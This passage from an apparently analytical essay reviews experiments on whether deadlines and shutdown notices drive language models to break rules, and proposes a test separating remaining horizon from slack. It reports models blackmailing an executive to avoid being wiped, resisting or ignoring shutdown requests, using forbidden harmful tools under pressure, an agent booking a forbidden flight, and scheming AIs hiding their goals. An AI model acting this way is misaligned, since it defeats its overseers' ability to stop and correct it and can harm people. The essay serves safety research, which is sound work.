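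Thornley admits two further gaps. A neutral agent may reason that surviving after resisting shutdown would be evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more in a long run if it resists. It may also gain by committing in advance to resist shutdown after good news and accept it after bad news. He expects both problems to be small in practice because resisting and making commitments use up resources, which the developer would have to check.

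### Offering a better alternative

Another response is to make compliance more rewarding for the agent. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly has different goals from its developer, is too weak to take over, and expects more capable models to replace it. The developer would offer it something it values, such as a donation to a cause of its choice, in return for honest work or for revealing its goals.

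Such an AI may have few good alternatives. It could hope that a later model will share its goals, but that wouldn't help if it cares mainly about itself. It could also hope that a later model will reward its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance. Redwood Research therefore thinks humans are in a better position than a later model to offer it a deal.

*a very simple model of ai dealmaking* describes how a deal raises the value of the best compliant option and so reduces the relative advantage of defiance. With the movable stop, the agent at its last opportunity expects 20.2 steps of reward from the attempt and 1 from complying, so an offer for compliance must be worth more than 19.2 steps. If the agent thinks it has only an even chance of receiving what it was offered, the offer must be twice as large. If the attempt would succeed 1% of the time, an offer worth 0.01 steps would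 be enough. Weak agents therefore require the smallest offers, which fits Redwood Research's focus on AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

The payment can influence the agent's last step only if it depends on what the agent does then, so it can't come much before the stop. But an agent that cares only about reward before it stops gains nothing from a later payment. Redwood Research expects developers to hold most of the money until better tools can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal, and acknowledges that this wouldn't work for an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources early. Delayed payment suits an AI with goals that outlast it, such as improving animal welfare.

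The AI also has to believe the offer. Developers often deceive models in tests, and they have an obvious motive to trick a model into revealing its goals. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies reserve a special marker for honest messages and compensate AIs for harms they suffer because they helped. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that a ban on lying to models would rule out many current tests. According to *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais*, the obstacles to such deals depend mostly on what the developer wants to buy and how it plans to pay.

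It is also unclear what AIs want, or whether a deal with one copy of a model binds the others. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work, let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, with up to $4,000 going to causes it chose. Claude took the offer more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objections with Fish did. A badly designed deal could even encourage the scheming it is meant to reveal, since an AI paid for each piece of evidence of its past scheming would have a reason to scheme and keep the evidence.

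## Testing the predictions on language models

The results so far describe agents that calculate perfectly. To find out whether language models behave the same way, we first have to sort the experiments by what they change. Some change the remaining horizon, h. Some change the slack by making a task hard or impossible to finish in time. Others give the model a chance to prevent itself from being stopped. If removing the slack leads to more rule-breaking, that is evidence about urgency, but only weak evidence about how the value of power depends on h.

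### Changing how many choices remain

The cleanest design is the Horizon task from psychology, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. As *CogBench* (2024) describes it, the experimenter sets the first four choices, so the player sees either two payouts from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six, so h differs while the evidence stays the same.

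The value of information depends on how many choices are left. Suppose one machine always pays 50, and an untried machine always pays either 40 or 58, with equal probability. With one choice left, the player should take the 50, because the untried machine pays 49 on average. With six left, a player who tries the new machine once and then keeps the better of the two earns 319 on average, compared with 300 for always using the familiar machine. A player who responds to h should therefore pick the less familiar machine more often at the start of six free choices than when only one remains. People do roughly this, exploiting what they know when they have one choice and shifting gradually from exploring to exploiting when they have six.

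Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 a text version of the task and found no sign that the model sought out the less familiar machine. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) repeated the experiment with other prompts and sampling settings, and got a more human-like balance of exploring and exploiting after simple changes to the prompt. These models are very old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the design is still useful because it changes h without giving the player a task to fail. It measures only the value of information, since the player has no resources to gather.

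*CEO-Bench* (2026) changes h in a setting where resources do matter. It puts language models in charge of a simulated business, normally for 500 days, and tells them to maximise their cash. In one variant the run lasts only 50 days. An agent that understood the change should have cut back on spending that would be slow to pay off. No model finished the short run with more cash than it started with. The models could have invested as if they had 500 days or just run the business badly, and the final balance can't distinguish between the two.

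Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, tested whether a model notices that it has reached its last useful choice. In their simulated laboratory, a model can accept a sample, reject it, or continue by measuring or tuning it further. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. In 1,200 of the cases, too little time remained for any more work, so continuing had no option value and the same effect as rejecting, minus a small penalty. The prompt gave the cutoff and the length of each action but didn't say that the decision was final.

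When Claude Haiku 5.5 answered without reasoning first, it earned 0.268 less per decision than the best possible choice. Most of that loss, 0.189, came from asking to continue when it should have accepted the sample. When it reasoned first, the total loss fell to 0.057, with 0.043 due to needless continuing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost only 0.062 even without reasoning first. Since a little reasoning removed most of the effect, Haiku's needless continuing more likely came from failing to work out that its time was up than from a preference for keeping its options open.

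### Telling a model how much time is left

A model can also know its deadline but fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had one model play a hiring manager and another a candidate, and gave them 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job offer. Each message used up the time a person would take to say it aloud, and the models knew this rule.

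When Sehgal and colleagues stated the time limit only at the start, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When they also gave the seconds remaining at every turn, the models reached a deal in 32%. The offers were worth about the same in both conditions, but the odds of a model accepting one were more than six times higher with the countdown. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, the models reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so they were able to negotiate.

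In another version, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a sentence telling the model that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. This produced even more deals than the countdown did. The sentence was the same at every turn, so it carried no information about h. A model that already conceded the right amount for the time remaining would have gained nothing from it.

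Other ways of drawing attention to the deadline worked less consistently. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Sehgal and colleagues ran the reminder and self-tracking conditions in separate batches, each with its own baseline, so the table shows the two baselines as a range.

| Model | Limit stated once | Limit repeated each turn | Model told to track time itself | Countdown each turn |
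|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40–43 | 47 | 56 | 68–70 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 7 | 36 | 23–24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16–19 | 16 | 14 | 28–35 |

Asking GPT-5.1-chat-latest to keep track of the time helped it more than the countdown did, but the same request didn't help GPT-5-mini at all. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of ten model configurations. In a second, harder negotiation, it raised the deal rate from zero to between 3% and 5% at the longer time limits. We therefore can't assume that a model told "you have h steps left" is acting on h, or that two phrasings of the same deadline will have the same effect.

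### Making the safe route fail

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, studied what models do when they can't finish a task safely. They wrote 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (behaviour such as copying oneself or taking over other agents). They combined each scenario with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks. In every task, they gave the model a safe tool and a harmful one. Their instructions stated that either tool would complete the task, but forbade the harmful one and described the damage it would do.

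Each time the model calls the safe tool correctly, the tool returns an error and a note that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. The model first has up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. The run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or gets through all the messages without using it.

On average, the twelve models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of tasks before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. Under time pressure alone, the final rate was 46.4%. Other kinds of pressure gave similar results, from 42.8% when the messages offered the model more influence and authority to 49.0% when they described financial losses. Threats to the model's own operation, including replacement, gave 45.3%. The rates differed widely between models.

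| Model | Before pressure | All six kinds | Time pressure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |

The last column does not isolate the effect of a deadline, because the messages about time also change in other ways. As the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away, the messages describe larger losses from delay, closer monitoring and more resources for the task, and their source changes from an automated notice to a senior executive.

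The 46.9% also counts a harmful choice at any point in the run, so it includes the 18.6%. A model that reaches the last message has had up to 156 turns to make such a choice, compared with 12 before the first message, and the safe tool may have failed many times by then. Sehwag and colleagues report no comparison in which the safe tool keeps failing for just as long without any pressure, so some of the rise could come from repeated failure alone.

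The timing of the harmful choices doesn't suggest that models gave in mainly because time was running out. From the averages that Sehwag and colleagues publish for all six kinds of pressure, we can estimate that about 13% of the runs still going ended in a harmful choice after the first and mildest message, and about 1% after the twelfth and strongest. If a shortage of time were the main cause, we'd expect that share to rise. The drop doesn't mean that strong pressure is harmless, because the runs that lasted until the twelfth message were those in which the model had already refused many times.

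The theory of urgency predicts that an agent that cares only about completing the task will choose the risky method when the safe one needs more time than remains and the risky one doesn't. In *PropensityBench* the safe method would never finish, however distant the deadline. The deadline could matter only if the model hoped someone would repair the tool in time. So the experiment measures how often models break a rule when obeying it means failure, and h matters little.

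In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) created a similar conflict by adding strict rules to existing tests of planning, web browsing and tool use. In one example, a user must be in Tokyo by 09:00 and the rules forbid air travel. The agent searches the rail routes, learns that the fastest train arrives five hours late, tries again several times, and then books a flight "as an exception". The slack is negative for the permitted method and positive for the forbidden one, as the theory requires.

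GPT-4o satisfied 71.1% of the safety rules under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its success at the user's goal rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence to the rules also fell under high pressure, from 69.2% to 46.8%, but it succeeded less often. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting made its adherence fall slightly further under pressure. Jiang and Tang also separated the part of the agent that plans from the messages about urgency and failure. This reduced the fall in adherence from 22 percentage points to 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o.

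Jiang and Tang report that when they removed the urgent language from the Tokyo case but kept the deadlock, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route was available. The slack was as negative as before. If that contrast holds beyond one example, the urgent language mattered at least as much as the lack of time.

### Announcing a stop

In 2025, Anthropic published a simulation in which a model manages a fictional company's email. The model reads messages showing that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and is having an affair. In the main version, the model's instructions also tell it to serve American interests, a goal its replacement won't share.

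Of the 16 models tested, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed most often, each in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80, DeepSeek-R1 in 79, and GPT-4o in 15. Llama 4 Maverick never did with this prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

Anthropic also removed the threat of replacement, the conflict of goals, or both. Models misbehaved when either was present and not when both were absent. Some models therefore acted against a planned stop even when they had no assigned goal to protect. But the experiment only compared a stop within hours or minutes with no stop at all. It doesn't show whether a model with a year left would behave the same way or wait, as we found an agent should if its chance of success isn't falling.

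Schlatter and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler setting, which Thorstad examines in detail. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them, partway through, that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67% when Schlatter and colleagues added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

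In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, followed up an early version of this work. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models exactly how to comply, by requesting the next problem, and the models stopped resisting shutdown. The models also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown would wipe them to make way for a more capable system. An agent that valued its own survival should have resisted harder after learning that. The original behaviour therefore looks more like an attempt to finish the assigned problems under conflicting instructions than self-preservation.

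Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which continuing to work did no harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. Both points limit what we can infer about catastrophe from the result. The task also can't distinguish a model that wanted to keep running from one that cared only about finishing its problems, because the shutdown always came before the model had finished them.

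*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a shutdown request interrupts ordinary work. The researchers took recordings of agents doing software work, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue. They collected 63,000 responses across seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six versions of the request and ten cutoff points. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine.

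Most models stopped almost every time. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (bug-fixing tasks), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and the other instructions about shutdown, the rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5% for Qwen, from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi K3 and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5. In about three quarters of these cases, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. Some of this may be sensible caution about a message of unknown origin. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one.

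Some models treated the request to stop as a deadline. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues found this reaction in only 4.2% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, and in a smaller share elsewhere. Models more often said that the work was nearly finished, as they did in 14.4% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench.

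The position of the request had no consistent effect on non-compliance. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9%, partly because Qwen treated late requests as less suspicious than early ones. In the developer sessions, it hardly changed. These results don't show the effect of the remaining horizon, h, which was in effect zero at every position. Five of the six requests told the model to stop at once, the sixth said that its task had been cancelled, and none gave it more time to work. Moving the request changed roughly how much work the model had already done.

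For the same reason, no model in *ShutdownMod* could plan around its stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would score as perfectly compliant. An agent that knows in advance when it will be stopped has time to try this kind of manipulation.

### What else changes with the deadline

The table sorts the experiments by the three factors we need to separate.

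| Experiment | Remaining horizon | Slack | Could the model prevent the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | One choice or six | No task to finish | No |
| *CEO-Bench* | 50 or 500 days | No task to finish | No |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 240 to 360 seconds | Larger with a longer limit | No |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Stated deadlines, from over six months to under an hour | None, as the safe tool never works | No |
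| Jiang and Tang, Tokyo case | One deadline | Negative for permitted routes | No |
| Anthropic | Hours or minutes, or no stop | No task to finish | Yes |
| Schlatter and colleagues | Until the next problem | Negative, as problems remain | Yes |
| Biyani and colleagues | Zero | Unfinished work in most cases | Only by ignoring the request |

Only the experiments in the first three rows vary h systematically, and none of them measures whether a model gathers fewer resources when it has less time to use them. In the negotiations, h and slack also increase together. The odds that a model accepted an offer were about five times higher with a 360-second limit than with a 240-second one, but this could be due to the longer horizon or to the extra time for reaching a deal.

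Task failure is a problem in most of the other rows. If a stop or deadline prevents a model trained to complete tasks from finishing its work, the model has a reason to break rules that is unrelated to how long it will go on running. To remove this reason, the experimenter has to give the model ample time to finish before the stop.

Wording can affect behavior more than h plausibly could. In the *ShutdownMod* runs without a signature check, the warning about the token budget led to 31.1% non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2, while a message that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt led to 3.1%. Both messages told the model to stop immediately. Sehwag and colleagues found that giving the harmful tool an innocent name raised its average use from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the instructions still warned against using it. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

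Role-play is harder to rule out. Anthropic wrote its emails to make blackmail look like the only option, for example by implying that other employees had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. A model might continue such a story the way stories usually go. But when Anthropic told Claude to decide first whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real. That counts against role-play, though what a model says about its situation may not reveal what drives its choice.

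A test based on ordinary work is harder to recognise as a test than one based on a story about blackmail. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but 0.79 for the recorded developer sessions, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use.

A longer run can itself change how a model behaves. Jiang and Tang extended a travel-planning task from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50. Even before they added any urgent language, the models followed fewer of the rules, probably because they lost track of them. An experimenter who increases h by lengthening the whole run may therefore find more rule-breaking and wrongly conclude that a longer future makes models more ambitious. The software that connects the model to its tools can also change the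 results. In *CEO-Bench*, models took far fewer turns per simulated day, and did worse, when they ran in Claude Code or Codex instead of a minimal program.

### A test that separates horizon from slack

We can design an experiment that avoids most of these problems. Suppose a model processes invoices, one per step, and knows that it will stop after h more steps. At the start, it can spend five steps applying for control of extra machines. The application succeeds half the time, and the model then processes four invoices per step. If it fails, the model can do no more work.

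The experimenter pays some models 1 point per invoice. Working straight through earns h points. The detour earns 0.5 × 4 × (h − 5) = 2(h − 5) on average, so it is better when

h > 10

The other models earn a point only if they complete an order of a stated size. An order of m invoices takes m steps without the detour, so the slack is h − m. Models rewarded per invoice receive an order of the same size, but can continue with other invoices at the same rate after finishing it.

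To vary h with slack fixed, the experimenter changes h and always sets the order at h − 2 invoices, so the model can finish with two steps to spare. To vary slack with h fixed, the experimenter keeps h at 8 and changes the size of the order. With 8 steps left, the model can process 8 invoices by working normally, or 12 if it takes the detour and the detour succeeds. A model rewarded for completing the order should therefore work normally on orders of up to 8 invoices and take the detour on orders of 9 to 12. It cannot complete a larger order either way.

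| How the model is paid | h varies, slack stays at 2 | Slack varies, h stays at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Per invoice | Takes the detour only with more than 10 steps left | Never takes the detour |
| On completion | Never takes the detour | Takes the detour when slack is between −1 and −4 |

The four predictions differ enough to identify several kinds of error. A model that ignores the clock will choose the detour equally often at every h, as would an agent with a constant discount factor and no stop. A model that grabs resources whenever time is short will take the detour at low h even when it is paid per invoice, the reverse of the prediction. If the method of payment makes no difference to the model's choices, the model is probably not working out what the resources are worth to it.

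We shouldn't expect a sharp switch at 10 steps. With 9 steps left, working earns 9 points and the detour 8, and with 11 they earn 11 and 12, so the wrong choice loses only one point. The experimenter should include values of h far from the threshold, such as 6 steps, where working earns 6 and the detour 2, and 30 steps, where they earn 30 and 50. About 93 independent runs at each value of h give the usual 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, a rise from 30% to 50% in how often a model takes the detour.

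A model could match the first prediction by following a rule of thumb, such as never starting anything new near the end. To check this, the experimenter can shorten the application from five steps to three, which lowers the break-even horizon from 10 steps to 6. A model that weighs the steps the application takes against the time left should change its behaviour when 7, 8 or 9 steps remain, while one following a fixed rule should not.

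The detour can fail, so the model's attitude to risk could also move the threshold. In another version, the application always succeeds but only doubles the model's speed. The detour again earns 2(h − 5), so the break-even horizon is still 10 steps. Any difference in the threshold between the two versions therefore reflects how the model treats risk, not how it treats time.

Every model should continue from the same recorded history, so that the run's length and content don't affect the result. Only the number of steps left and, where necessary, the size of the order should change. Biyani and colleagues' method of cutting a recording and inserting a message suits this well. The deadline should be a number of steps, because Sehgal and colleagues found that models handle turns much better than seconds, and because reasoning uses up real time. In Barazandeh and colleagues' experiment, Haiku's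 most valuable answers used more than 400 tokens of reasoning, and none arrived within a 2.1-second deadline.

At every turn, the experimenter should tell the model how many steps are left, using the same neutral sentence. The experimenter could add a line about urgency in half the runs to compare its effect with that of h. The model should also be told that nobody can move the stop, that the extra machines return to their owner afterwards, and that only points earned before the stop count. Otherwise it might reasonably gather resources until the end.

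Some models may misunderstand the problem. To check for this, the experimenter can ask the model, in separate copies of each run, how many steps remain and what each plan would earn. If the model answers correctly and still takes the detour with six steps left, its choice reveals something about its preferences. Wrong answers show only that it couldn't do the calculation or didn't try.

In the basic version, the operator permits the detour. If the detour broke a rule, a well-trained model might refuse it at every h, and the experiment would measure obedience rather than the effect of h. After measuring this baseline, the experimenter can forbid the detour and check whether violations depend on h in the same way. A model that breaks the rule only when slack is negative needs different safeguards from one that breaks it only when it has a long future ahead.

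The last addition is a stop that the model can move. Suppose the model is rewarded per invoice and can try once for 20 more steps, with a 20% chance of success, but stops immediately if it fails. If it must decide now or never, it should try only with fewer than 5 steps left, by our earlier threshold. If it can choose when to try, it should wait until its last step. Comparing these runs with runs of the same model where the stop can't be moved would show how many of its late risks come from the chance of an extension.

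None of the experiments in this section varies remaining horizon and slack independently in this way. *CEO-Bench* comes closest to the first half of the test, because its short and long versions use the same simulated business. A log of each model's purchases and the days remaining at each one would be enough to check whether models make slow investments less often when they have 50 days instead of 500.
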